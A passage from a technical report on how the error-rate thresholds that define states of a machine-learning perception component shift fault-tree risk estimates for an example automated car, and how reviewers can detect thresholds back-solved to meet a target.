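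The detector's state probabilities can also change in only one way when a threshold moves. When the failed threshold rises from 8% to 10%, every demand that leaves the failed state becomes degraded. Standard sensitivity analysis would instead increase the other two probabilities in proportion to their size. That would move 88% of these demands to the nominal state, although their error rates are between 8% and 10%. Bertens and colleagues warn that proportional adjustment does not work when a variable has more than two bands.

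In this case the mistake hardly matters, because the estimate would be 2.14 in 10,000 instead of 2.18. But if the degraded state had a conditional value of 0.5 instead of 0.05, proportional adjustment would almost double the apparent effect of moving the threshold. The analyst also has to update any other probability that depends on the detector's state. For example, if the brake fails more often when the detector is in its failed state, redefining that state also changes the brake's failure probabilities.

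### A model with healthy, compromised and non-functional modules

A model of learned components shows the difference between varying a conditional value and moving a threshold. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) divides perception modules into three states. A healthy module works normally, a compromised one still responds but makes more errors, and a non-functional one does not respond.

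In one study, three neural networks trained to recognise German traffic signs had an average error rate of 0.063. To create compromised versions, a fault-injection tool inserted one random weight, between −10 and 30, into a layer of each network, which raised the average error rate to 0.240. The random seeds were chosen so that the three compromised networks would have similar accuracy, so 0.240 is the average for those three faults, not for such faults in general.

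In their model, a module is healthy for 1,523 seconds on average, then compromised for another 1,523 seconds, and then non-functional for half a second while it restarts. It therefore spends just under half its time in each of the first two states. The reliability of a single module, meaning the probability of a correct output, is

0.49992 × (1 − 0.0629) + 0.49992 × (1 − 0.2404) = 0.848

Wen and colleagues then vary the error rate of compromised modules from 0.1 to 0.6. The same formula gives a reliability of 0.918 at 0.1 and 0.668 at 0.6, which matches the 27% drop they report. The module is compromised half of the time throughout this test. This is a sensible way to study how harmful an attack is, but moving a threshold would also change how much time the module spends in each state.

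Suppose, for illustration, that the module spends 20% of its total time compromised with an error rate of 0.10 and 30% compromised with an error rate of 0.334, which preserves the compromised average of 0.240. Raising the threshold between healthy and compromised above 0.10 would reclassify the milder part as healthy. The compromised error rate would rise to 0.334, but the compromised share would fall to 30% and the healthy error rate would rise to about 0.073. The module's reliability would still be 0.848. Entering 0.334 into the original formula without changing the shares would give 0.801.

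### When a worse label improves the result

Moving demands into the failed state always raises the estimated risk of the example car if the conditional values stay fixed. In a system with a voter, which combines the outputs of several modules, a similar change can lower the estimated risk. Wen and colleagues calculate a reliability of 0.882 for two healthy modules and one compromised module, but 0.977 for two healthy modules and one non-functional module. Relabelling the compromised module as non-functional would therefore seem to prevent about four fifths of the errors.

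This is because the voter's rule depends on how many modules respond. With three, it follows the majority, but with two, it gives an output only if they agree and otherwise skips the image. The model treats a skip as safe, so only images that both modules get wrong reduce the reliability. Wen and colleagues estimate that when one healthy module is wrong, another is also wrong with probability 0.37. Both are therefore wrong on 0.37 × 0.063 = 2.3% of images, and exactly one is wrong on 7.9%. If those 7.9% counted as failures, the reliability of the pair would fall from 0.977 to 0.897.

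The direction of the effect depends on whether the model counts skips as failures or successes. If skips are failures, the pair succeeds only when both healthy modules are right. The majority of three is then right as well, so keeping the weak module can never make things worse. If skips are successes, the pair fails only when both healthy modules are wrong. In the model, the majority of three is then wrong too, so keeping the weak module can never help.

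The size of the effect depends on the reliability formulas. The formula that gives 0.882 overstates the damage because it assumes that the compromised module shares many errors with the healthy ones. If its errors were independent of theirs, the reliability would be 0.958.

The formula's reliability of 0.882 is too low, even with the strongest possible dependence. At least one healthy module is wrong on 10.25% of images, and a majority of the three can be wrong only on those images, so the reliability must be at least 0.897. The formula gives an error probability of 11.8%, apparently because it counts some joint errors more than once.

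| Assumption about the compromised module's errors | Two healthy, one compromised | Two healthy, one non-functional: skips are successes | Two healthy, one non-functional: skips are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.882 | 0.977 | 0.897 |
| Strongest possible dependence | 0.897 | 0.977 | 0.897 |
| Independent of the healthy modules | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.897 |

Another anomaly in the published results is that three compromised modules have a higher reliability (0.927) than two healthy modules and one compromised module. In the formula for three modules in the same state, one term has an extra factor of the error rate that is not in the general formula Wen and colleagues quote earlier. The general formula gives 0.799 for three compromised modules and 0.947 for three healthy ones, instead of 0.927 and 0.989. With that correction, relabelling even a healthy module as non-functional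 would improve the result if skips count as successes.

The figure for two modules applies only if the real voter ignores the third. If an analyst relabels the weak module but the voter still counts its output, the calculation uses the wrong voting rule. Disconnecting the module would make the label correct, but the car would have no sign reading on about 8% of images. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that two modules lose their advantage over three if skipping is unsafe, and note that safety-critical systems usually limit consecutive skips.

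An earlier paper, *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation* by Mendonça, Machida and Völp, models a four-module system that makes an error only if at least three modules are wrong. It assumes error rates of 0.08 for healthy modules and 0.5 for compromised ones. Its formulas give a reliability of 0.96 for two healthy and two compromised modules. Relabelling one compromised module as non-functional raises the reliability to 0.98, but relabelling both reduces it to zero because the voter can no longer get the three matching outputs it requires.

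A threshold with this kind of effect can have more than one break-even value. The system might miss its target at both ends of the range and meet it in the middle, so testing only the two ends is not enough.

The assumed error rate of 0.5 also affects which design looks better. At that rate, Mendonça and colleagues find that a six-module system with regular restarts is more reliable than a four-module system without them, but this holds only if the error rate of a compromised module is above about 0.3. Wen and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.240, which would favour the four-module system if everything else stayed the same.

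### What recent studies have tested

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the accuracy thresholds between a learned component's states and use a risk model to calculate how the probability of harm changes. Several studies do part of this.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* comes closest to testing the thresholds of a whole model. Its aircraft warning system looks for a No Entry sign in 12 successive images and confirms the sign if it is detected in at least 6. The target is to miss a sign on fewer than 2 taxi operations in 10,000. The paper tries different voting thresholds and error rates, and finds that the 6-image rule reaches that limit when the detector misses the sign in 12.4% of images. It then requires a miss rate of at most 10%, which leaves a margin.

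At a 10% error rate per image, the study's formula gives about 0.5 missed signs in 10,000 operations. Requiring 7 detections in the 12 images instead of 6 would raise this to 5.4, well above the target, and requiring 5 would lower it to 0.03. These figures assume that errors in successive images are independent, which is optimistic when all 12 show the same sign in the same light. The voting threshold is also operational, and the model does not divide the detector's accuracy into bands.

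In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise to the camera images of a driving model and looked for the strongest noise at which its average path error rose by less than 15%. When they changed this accuracy threshold to 10% or 20%, the strongest acceptable noise in each driving scenario moved by at most one step on a four-step scale. They did not calculate a probability of harm.

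In their results, the average error for clips with a labelled scenario was 2.214 metres at the strongest noise level, just over the 2.209 metres that the 15% limit allowed. A break-even calculation would have shown that a limit of 15.3% was enough to raise the overall noise tolerance from the third step to the fourth.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calculates bounds on the failure probability of systems in which several language models vote. It varies a different input, the voter's failure probability, and finds that once this reaches 5%, the lower bound for the group is no better than for its middle-ranked member.

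*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI, measures how many patients change category when a decision threshold moves. In the pedestrian example, this count would be higher for the degraded threshold because more demands lie near it, even though moving it affects the risk estimate less.

Earthquake engineers have calculated how changing the definition of failure affects a risk estimate, although their figures do not apply to learned components. *Influence of damage state threshold variability on the seismic vulnerability analysis* (2025) applies thresholds from several standards to a masonry aqueduct. The choice of thresholds significantly changed the estimated probability of damage at a given level of shaking, and the study recommends setting thresholds separately for each structure.

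De Risi, Goda and Tesfamariam (2019), in *Multi-dimensional damage measure for seismic reliability analysis*, also include how often strong shaking occurs. They modelled four concrete buildings and defined damage by two measurements, the largest sideways movement during an earthquake and the movement that remained afterwards. They combined these measurements using four different rules. For example, one rule counted a building as failed if either measurement exceeded its limit, and another only if both did. For severe damage, the choice of rule changed the probability of failure by up to 10% on average and by as much as 50% in some cases. It made no significant difference for damage states in which the buildings still behaved elastically.

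The same problem could arise with a pedestrian detector if an analyst defined its failed state by both missed pedestrians and false alarms. The analyst would then have to test the rule for combining the two measures as well as the thresholds.

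## Using more bands, overlapping bands or no bands

The failed threshold's break-even value of 9.2% lies within its justified range, so a stronger argument for 8% would not settle whether the example car meets its target. Instead, the analyst can change the model by using more bands, letting neighbouring bands overlap, or working directly with the error rate.

### How many bands are enough

Extra bands help only if they have suitable conditional values. Splitting the nominal band into ten would not change the effect of moving the failed threshold, because that effect comes from the jump in conditional value between 0.05 and 1.

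A safer method is to calculate the estimate twice, first using the lowest error rate in each band as its conditional value and then using the highest. This gives the lowest and highest possible results. If the state probabilities are correct, the true value must lie between them, however the error rates are spread within each band.

Reliability theorists have used finite models in a similar way. *Structural properties of continuum systems* (1990) derives bounds for systems with continuous states and shows how multi-state systems can approximate such systems. *Estimation of boundary points for continuum-state system reliability measures* (Lisnianski, 2001) uses a finite model to estimate such bounds.

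The table applies the method to the detector, with bands of equal width up to 16% and one more band for everything above.

| Band width | Number of bands | Lowest possible, per 10,000 demands | Highest possible, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 2% | 9 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 17 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5% | 33 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Halving the width roughly halves the gap. With 33 bands, even the highest possible value is below the target of 2.5, so the analyst can accept the car without assuming anything about the error rates inside a band.

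Twenty bands of equal width would bring the highest possible value just below the target, but 11 of unequal width are enough, with thresholds at 0.5%, 1%, 1.6%, 2.3%, 3.1%, 4.1%, 5.4%, 7.3%, 10.4% and 18%. The bands are narrow at low error rates, where most demands are, and widen as demands become rarer. For an exponential distribution, if d is the width of one band divided by the mean error rate, the best width for the next band is (e^d − 1) times the mean.

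### Where to put narrow bands

The best placement of the thresholds depends on what the model has to calculate. Zwirglmaier and Straub (2015), in *A discretization procedure for rare events in Bayesian networks*, studied failures with a sharp boundary, such as an aircraft needing more runway than the airport has. Their network must update the probability of failure quickly when new measurements arrive.

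Before any measurement, the network gives the exact failure probability with any number of intervals, much as re-estimated band means always give the detector's true average. Errors appear during updating, when a measurement changes the probability of each interval but the network keeps the old failure probability within it. If the failure boundary passes through an interval, that old value is wrong because the measurement also changes the relative probability of safe and unsafe values within the interval.

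With one variable, a threshold exactly at the failure boundary removes the error. With two or more, the boundary usually cuts across the grid of intervals, so some cells contain both safe and unsafe values. Zwirglmaier and Straub found that the best grids had narrow intervals around the most likely failure point and about the same number of intervals for each variable. In test problems with two to four variables and 8 to 15 intervals per variable, the updated probabilities were wrong by 1% to 26%.

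The detector's model has the same weakness. Suppose the analyst calculates the band means from all driving (1.37%, 5.37% and 10%) and then applies the model to night driving, where the error rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4%. Updating only the state probabilities gives 3.5 top events per 10,000 demands instead of the correct 4.0. The nine bands in the table would give 3.88, and the 33 bands would give 3.96. Most of the remaining error with 33 bands comes from the open-ended band above 16%, so splitting that band would help more than narrowing the others.

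An analyst can't directly apply the advice to concentrate on the failure point, because the detector can miss a pedestrian at any error rate. But the advice applies to an operational threshold. If the car switches the detector off at an 8% error rate, a band has to end at exactly 8%.

### Letting software place the bands

In dynamic discretisation, software chooses the intervals while it calculates. It splits the interval with the highest entropy error in half, then recalculates and repeats until the error is acceptable. Entropy error is roughly the information lost by ignoring variation inside an interval.

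Fenton, Radliński and Neil, in *Improved Bayesian Networks for Software Project Risk Assessment Using Dynamic Discretisation*, applied this method to a network that predicts software defects. The original network had fixed intervals, one of which covered every amount of new code from 500,000 to 10 million lines. With dynamic intervals, most predicted means and medians fell, by 3% to 80%. In one scenario, the mean number of remaining defects fell from 668 to 179 with a limit of 10 iterations, and to 161 with a limit of 25. The average calculation took 13 seconds with fixed intervals, 19 seconds with the limit of 10 iterations and 123 seconds with the limit of 25.

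Fenton and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the last interval in each range. Even a small probability there can pull the mean upwards if the interval extends to very high values. The detector's failed band has the same problem. It runs from 8% to 100%, so its midpoint is 54%, more than five times its average of 10%. Fenton and colleagues compared two versions of the network and did not check predictions against actual defect counts, but the lower figures corrected a pessimistic bias they had noticed in projects outside the network's original scope.

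The algorithm makes intervals narrow where probability is high, which for the detector would be at low error rates. Zwirglmaier and Straub warn that the tails need care when events are rare, and suggest using their grid as the starting point for a dynamic method.

Analysts who use software to set the bands still need to explain their choice. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for finding causal relationships in data, notes that most discretisation methods still require users to choose the number and placement of intervals. Different choices make studies hard to reproduce and compare.

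### What extra bands cost

Extra bands multiply the number of combinations a probability table must cover. Zwirglmaier and Straub's runway model has two outcomes and divides three variables into 15, 10 and 9 intervals, so its table has 2 × 15 × 10 × 9 = 2,700 entries. They put the practical limit at about five to eight variables and kept the runway model small by leaving out seven of its ten variables.

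Narrow bands also contain less data. In 10,000 test demands, the detector's failed band would contain about 183 demands and 18 misses, enough to measure its average error rate to within about 20%. A band from 8% to 10% would have only 10 misses, and the estimate of its average error rate would typically be off by about 30%. The band above 16% would have three demands and probably no misses.

In *Structurally aware discretisation for Bayesian networks*, Mayfield, Bertone and colleagues addressed this problem in a model that predicts taste and odour problems in drinking water. They had 189 records. Their algorithm merges bins until each has at least 10 records, then tries to ensure at least 4 records for every combination of linked variables.

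More bins did not reliably improve the predictions. The score used here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen problem case above a problem-free one. In one network, the algorithm scored 0.94 with about 4 bins per variable and 0.89 with about 9. In another, which used bins with equal numbers of records, the score rose from 0.79 with 4 bins to 0.83 with 15. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated trials.

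### Thresholds that discard data

A threshold can do more damage if it determines which data enter the model. Lewis and Groth (2023), in *A comparison of DBN model performance in SIPPRA health monitoring*, built 56 models of a nuclear reactor that has had a sudden power surge. The models had the same structure and states, but Lewis and Groth filled the probability tables from different selections of simulated data.

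Four models used readings at fixed intervals of between 9 and 1,200 seconds. Another four used only readings taken while reactivity, which indicates whether the chain reaction is speeding up, exceeded a threshold. The other 48 switched between two sampling intervals when reactivity crossed a threshold. Lewis and Groth compared the models' results with a baseline of 2.77 in 10 million from the accident simulations.

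| Data used | Estimate, per 10 million | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,200 seconds | 2.68 | −3% |
| Every 120 seconds | 2.59 | −6% |
| Reactivity at or above 0.02 | 0.80 | −71% |
| Reactivity at or above 0 | 0.52 | −81% |
| Every 1,200 seconds, switching to every 120 | 0.87 | −69% |
| Every 120 seconds, switching to every 1,200 | 2.47 | −11% |

The reactivity thresholds removed whole accident scenarios. At the highest threshold, some table cells had no data, including those for a degraded or enhanced backup cooling system. Lewis and Groth advise against selecting data this way.

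It is less clear whether more frequent readings help. Lewis and Groth report that the error grew as the interval between readings shortened, but the conference version, *Impact of Complex Engineering System Data Stream Discretization Techniques*, reports that the 9-second model was the closest to the baseline. Shorter intervals took longer to process. Lewis and Groth extrapolate that building the tables from readings every 0.1 seconds would take about 284 days.

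They studied one type of accident and left the binning of component values to future work, so their percentages do not apply to error-rate bands. But engineers could make the same mistake with a detector. If they logged only demands with an error rate above 4%, the average error rate in their data would be 6%, three times the true figure.

### Overlapping bands

Overlapping bands remove the jump at a threshold. They come from fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to a set. A membership function assigns each value a degree of membership from 0 (not in the set) to 1 (fully in it).

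Suppose membership in the detector's failed state rises in a straight line between error rates of 6% and 10%:

m(R) = (R − 0.06) / 0.04

Membership in the failed state, m(R), is 0 below that range and 1 above it. Within the range, the detector's membership in the degraded state is 1 − m(R). At an error rate of 7%, the detector is 0.25 failed and 0.75 degraded.

The analyst can use these memberships to weight the conditional values. The model's miss probability is then 0.525 × 0.05 + 0.475 × 1 = 0.50 at an error rate of 7.9% and 0.55 at 8.1%, instead of 0.05 and 1. But the smoother values are not more accurate. At an error rate of 7%, the model's miss probability is now 0.29 instead of 0.05.

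Overlapping bands also need more parameters. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* defines a trapezoidal membership function by four numbers: where membership starts to rise, where it reaches 1, where it starts to fall and where it returns to 0. The analyst has to justify each number and the choice of straight lines rather than curves. The table shows how much the start and end of the overlap matter.

| Failed membership rises from 0 to 1 between | Top events per 10,000 demands |
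|---|---|
| No overlap (threshold at 8%) | 3.3 |
| 7% and 9% | 3.4 |
| 6% and 10% | 3.6 |
| 4% and 12% | 4.7 |
| 5% and 9% | 4.9 |
| 8% and 12% | 2.3 |

Widening the overlap around 8% raises the estimate because more demands lie just below 8% than just above it. Moving the overlap has much the same effect as moving a sharp threshold. With an overlap 4 percentage points wide, the estimate meets the target when the midpoint is 9.5%, compared with 9.2% for a sharp threshold. If the analyst instead re-estimated the conditional values, weighting each demand by its membership in each band, the estimate would be 2.0 for any overlap.

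Membership is easy to confuse with probability. A membership of 0.25 at an error rate of 7% does not mean there is a 25% chance that the true rate is above 8%. Even if the rate is known to be exactly 7%, the membership is still 0.25, and further testing would not change it.

The rules for combining memberships also differ from those for probabilities. In an example from *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, a road trip fails if the car breaks down and the phone fails. The car's probability of breaking down is 0.46. The phone's probability of failing is either 0.5, with membership 0.7, or 0.8, with membership 1. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the trip a failure probability of 0.23, with membership 0.7, or 0.368, with membership 1. The memberships add up to 1.7, so they can't be probabilities of alternative outcomes.

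That paper applies fuzziness to uncertain failure probabilities rather than to overlapping states. The same approach could help with the detector if the analyst were unsure of the failed state's conditional value. If the analyst treated that value as an interval from 0.1 to 1, the risk estimate would range from 1.6 to 3.3 in 10,000, the two earlier estimates, and this range includes the target.

*Reliability Modeling and Analysis of Communication Networks* (2016) suggests fuzzy logic for systems that become partly functional before they fail, but only where the analysis does not need precise results. An acceptance decision with a numerical target usually needs them.

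### Working without bands

An analyst who has the error rates themselves can use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with many randomly drawn inputs:

1. Draw an error rate R from its distribution across demands.
2. Apply any rule by which the real system responds to R.
3. Calculate the probability of the top event for that demand, which is R × 0.01 in the example.
4. Repeat, and average the results.

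For the detector, the average is 2.0 in 10,000, and with 10,000 draws its standard error is about 1% of that. Simulating whether each demand ends in a top event would take about 50 million draws to reach the same precision, because the event is rare.

If two components work in the same conditions, the simulation should use one draw of R for both. This preserves all of their shared variation, including the part that bands lose. Separate draws would halve the estimated rate of joint misses in the earlier two-detector example.

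Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) proposes a version of this method for autonomous vehicles. The company argues that a single failure probability is adequate for hardware but not for software or machine-learning components. Its method therefore gives each basic event a histogram of failure rates, based on simulated and real driving. It then uses Monte Carlo sampling to draw values from these histograms and combines them through the fault tree to produce a histogram for the top event.

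The company also compares histograms from simulated and real driving, using a measure of difference called Kullback–Leibler divergence. It acknowledges that there is no clear way to decide how small the divergence must be. It also warns that the results depend on the quality of the fault tree, which may omit unknown causes of failure, and that there may be better ways to build the histograms.

The method still uses some thresholds. A histogram has bins, and Edge Case Research builds its histograms from the time between violations, so it must define a violation. Elsewhere, the proposal counts a safety indicator as violated when it crosses a set threshold.

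Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW estimated the risk of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. They measure the uncertainties in the system and its surroundings and combine them by simulation.

Werling and colleagues use a simplified example without bands, in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 and, if the sensors fail independently, a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000 that at least two miss the same pedestrian. The definition of a miss still contains a threshold, because a detection counts only if it comes early enough for the car to stop.

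### When the assumed distribution matters

Without bands, the result can depend on the shape of the distribution instead. In *Study on the Influence of Component Uncertainty on Reliability Estimation*, Zhang and Mostashari simulated a network of nine links with continuously varying capacities. The network succeeded if it could carry a load of 8.8. Its reliability was 97.83% with lognormally distributed capacities and 96.96% with normally distributed capacities that had the same means and standard deviations.

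The second figure implies 40% more failures than the first. Zhang and Mostashari call the difference significant, but they ran only 2,000 trials per case and report no statistical test. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

If the detector's error rate followed a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the exponential one, both 2%, the estimates for one detector and for two in the same conditions would not change, because they depend only on the mean and variance. But three detectors would all miss on 0.64 demands in 10,000 instead of 0.48, and error rates above 16% would be about five times as common. In a highly redundant system, the analyst therefore has to justify the tail of the distribution as carefully as a threshold.

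### When 2.0 in 10,000 is correct

The continuous estimate of 2.0 is correct for the example as defined, because nothing in the car changes at 4% or 8% and the brake's failure probability is the same on every demand. The estimate also depends on the average error rate of 2% being representative of real driving.

A simulation that ignores an operational threshold gives the wrong risk estimate. For example, if the car switched the detector off at 8% and had only the emergency brake to rely on, a simulation that ignored the switch-off would still estimate the risk at 2.0 in 10,000 instead of 3.6 in 10,000, and would wrongly show the car meeting its target.

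The remedy is to include the switching rule in step 2 of the simulation, along with any safeguard that takes over when the detector is off. With the brake still available as a backup, the car meets the target only if that safeguard fails on fewer than about 37% of the demands that occur while the detector is off. If the switch responds to a noisy monitor rather than to R itself, the simulation must also include the monitor's errors.

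| Situation | Suitable model | What the analyst still has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| The tree needs only an average, and nothing responds to the error rate | No bands | That the test data represent real use |
| The system acts at a set error rate | A band boundary at that rate, or a simulation of the rule | The failure probability of whatever takes over |
| Several components share conditions | A simulation with shared draws | The tail of the distribution, and any other shared causes |
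| New measurements regularly update a small model | More bands, narrowest where updating causes the largest errors | Enough data in every band |
| Only band totals are available | The existing bands, with lowest and highest possible estimates | The state probabilities |
| States are expert judgements without measured error rates | Overlapping bands, for rough comparisons | The position, width and shape of each overlap |

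## Checking whether a threshold was chosen to reach a target

An analyst who keeps the bands can start from the acceptance target and solve for the threshold that meets it. The finished fault tree doesn't show whether the threshold was chosen this way or for a good reason, so a reviewer needs other evidence.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone choosing a machine-learning component's thresholds to reach a target, but regulators know the more general practice of carrying out a risk assessment to justify a decision that somebody has already made. JOIFF's *Incident Report* lists this practice among the pitfalls from *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive that uses 26 case studies.

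### How little has to change

With thresholds of 4% and 8%, the example car has 3.3 top events per 10,000 demands against a target of 2.5. Any of the changes below would bring the estimate down to the target. In every row, the detector still misses 200 pedestrians in 10,000 demands.

| Change to the model | Top events per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| Raise the failed threshold from 8% to 9.2% | 2.5 |
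| Lower the failed state's conditional value from 1 to 0.57 | 2.5 |
| Add a "severely degraded" band from 8% to 10%, with a conditional value of 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Raise the failed threshold to 8.5% and lower the failed state's conditional value to 0.72 | 2.5 |

Each change is easy to defend. A threshold of 9.2% is inside the justified range of 7% to 10%. A conditional value of 0.57 is still more than five times the failed band's average error rate, and 0.3 is more than three times the average in the new band. The last row splits the adjustment between two numbers, so each change is less noticeable.

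In this example, the back-solved estimate leads to the right decision because the true risk, 2.0 in 10,000, is below the target. With a worse detector, whose mean error rate was 3%, the true risk would be 3.0 in 10,000, which is above the target. The original thresholds would give an estimate of 8.7 in 10,000, but raising the failed threshold to 16.1% would lower it to 2.5, and the car would pass when it should fail.

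An analyst can also arrive at a favourable threshold without intending to. Suppose the analyst picks a failed threshold at random between 7% and 10%, where every value is defensible. The car meets its target with 27% of these picks. If the analyst picks again only when the car misses its target, that decision about when to stop is enough to raise the chance of passing to 47% with a second pick and 61% with a third.

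### The "optimal" cutpoint in medicine

Medical statisticians have measured the effect of a similar search. To find out whether a substance in a tumour predicts relapse, researchers often split patients into those with low and high levels of it and compare how long the two groups survive. Some try every observed value as the dividing line and keep the one with the lowest P-value, which they call the "optimal" cutpoint. They often describe this search in their methods.

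Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, warned against this method. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, reports that the search raises the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to about 40%, and that a reported P-value of 0.002 is equivalent to a genuine 0.05. In a few recent issues of one cancer journal, Altman found three studies that had apparently used the method. In one of them, correction raised the P-value of one marker from 0.0224 to 0.29 and that of another from 0.0028 to 0.06.

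Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher reproduced the effect in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, using data on 109 breast cancer patients. Their marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. They shuffled its values randomly among the patients, which removed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cutpoint. They found a "significant" difference in 44 of 100 repetitions.

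They corrected the P-values with a formula that allows for the search:

corrected P = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln[(1 − ε)² / ε²] + 4φ(z) / z

Here z is the normal test statistic for the lowest P-value, φ is the standard normal density, and ε is the share of patients excluded from the search at each end of the range. In the unshuffled data, the best cutpoint had a P-value of 0.007, so z is 2.70 and φ(z) is 0.0105. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a corrected P-value of 0.107 + 0.016 = 0.123, which is no longer significant. In the shuffled data, the correction reduced the false positives from 44 to 5, the number expected at a 5% significance level.

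The search also exaggerates the size of the effect. In the unshuffled data, patients above the cutpoint appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of those below it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 4.43. Holländer and colleagues shrank the estimate to 2.10. They then repeated the whole search on resampled sets of patients to account for uncertainty about the cutpoint. This widened the interval to 0.74 to 5.97, which is compatible with no effect.

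Another remedy is cross-validation, which chooses the cutpoint using some of the patients and applies it to the others. In Faraggi and Simon's simulations (*A simulation study of cross-validation*, 1996), the ordinary search overestimated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation underestimated it by at most 5%.

Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, deliberately searched for a cutpoint to see whether they could produce a link between a gene's activity and survival with brain cancer. They got a P-value of 0.004, but the link was no longer statistically significant after correction for the search.

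### Why new data do not expose a back-solved threshold

An "optimal" cutpoint can fail in new patients because the search for it partly fits chance patterns in the original group that do not recur. When Donnini and colleagues used the gene's activity without any cutpoint, the estimated effect differed in direction between groups of patients, and the combined groups showed no reliable link between the gene's activity and survival.

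A back-solved threshold would pass the same test. Suppose a reviewer collected 10,000 new demands for the example detector. About 101 of them, give or take 10, would have error rates above 9.2%, so the estimate would again be 2.5 top events per 10,000, give or take 0.1. The new estimate might be slightly above the target, since the analyst set the original one exactly at the target, but it would not return to 3.3. New data can't contradict the threshold, because it is part of the definition of failure and not a prediction about the detector.

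New data can test the conditional values, but they would give no reason to prefer either threshold. They would show that the detector misses about 11% of pedestrians when its error rate is above 9.2%, and 10% when its error rate is above 8%. The model assumes 100% in both cases, so it is wrong in the same way under both thresholds.

Statisticians can calculate how often a useless marker would seem to work and correct the P-value for that. This correction has no counterpart for an analysis threshold either, because there is no true threshold to find, and so no equivalent of a useless marker.

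The only way to check the choice of threshold is to see whether crossing it has consequences. A threshold of 9.2% would be justified if the car switched the detector off at that level, or if tests showed that a backup could no longer compensate at that level. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* similarly recommends that the cutpoint for a diagnostic test suit the disease.

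Some of this evidence may arrive only after a system is in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for losses that occur although no lower-level warning indicator has crossed its threshold. Engineers could compare the number of misses the detector makes in the degraded state with the number the model predicts. They should include misses after which the brake prevented a collision, because these are about 99 times as common as collisions.

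### What a reviewer can check

The date on which the analyst fixed the threshold is useful only when compared with what the analyst knew by then. A threshold fixed before the first run of the fault tree may still have been chosen to reach a target, because anyone who knows that error rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2% can calculate the 9.2% threshold by hand. The reviewer should check whether the threshold was fixed before the first test results, including those for earlier versions of the detector. Version-control records and meeting minutes are better evidence of the date than one typed into the final report.

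A missing date is not evidence that someone manipulated the threshold. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a case study of a public-sector machine-learning project, found no shared numerical threshold for accepting the classifier. The project's documents contained 61 criteria, mostly technical metrics and checks that the software worked, and only one recorded a judgement by subject experts. The project recorded few of the reasons that decided whether the classifier was accepted.

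A reviewer who has the raw error rates can see which demands changed state. Raising the failed threshold from 8% to 9.2% reclassifies about 83 demands in 10,000. The detector actually misses about 7 of these. The model originally counted all 83 as misses, which was far too many, and now counts about 4, which is too few. In a real dataset, the reviewer could also see whether these demands came mostly from one condition, such as heavy rain at night, and ask why the detector no longer counts as failed there.

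The reviewer should also calculate the break-even threshold and compare it with the one in the model. A close match deserves a question but proves little. Suppose that 1 analyst in 100 back-solves the threshold and lands no more than 0.1 percentage points above break-even, and that honest thresholds are spread evenly between 7% and 10%. About 1 honest threshold in 30 would then land in the same place by chance. The probability that a threshold found there is back-solved would be

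0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/30) = 23%

These proportions are invented, but they show why a reviewer who sees a suspicious number should ask for the reasons behind it rather than accuse the analyst. A large gap does not rule out a threshold chosen to reach the target, because an analyst could round 9.2% up to 10% and get a tidier threshold and an even lower estimate.

Comparing the threshold used in the analysis with those used in operation can reveal a conflict. If the maintenance manual requires the fleet operator to withdraw a car when its detector reaches an error rate of 8%, but the fault tree classes a detector with a 9% error rate as degraded rather than failed, the company is using two definitions of unacceptable performance. There may be a good reason, such as a deliberate margin for maintenance, but the company should state it in the safety documents.

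Definitions should also stay the same across versions and projects. Suppose an update raises the detector's mean error rate from 2% to 2.2%, and the analyst also raises the failed threshold from 8% to 9.2%. The estimate falls from 3.3 to 3.1 in 10,000, although the new version misses 10% more pedestrians. If both versions were assessed with the same threshold, the estimate would rise, from 3.3 to 4.2 in 10,000 at 8% or from 2.5 to 3.1 at 9.2%.

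Inconsistent definitions have caused problems in medicine. Altman describes a review that combined 11 studies of cathepsin D, a protein measured in breast tumours. The studies' cutpoints ranged from 24 to 78 picomoles per milligram, and their estimates of relative risk varied widely. Altman thought searches for the best cutpoint probably caused some of this variation, but the review had not compared results by the method used to choose the cutpoint.

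### Good reasons for a late change

Some thresholds have to change after the results are known. The analyst may find that the original threshold referred to single images while the error rates refer to whole encounters. Engineers may add a rule that switches the detector off at a certain error rate, or new tests may show that the emergency brake is weaker at night than the analyst assumed. A regulator may publish a definition that every manufacturer has to use.

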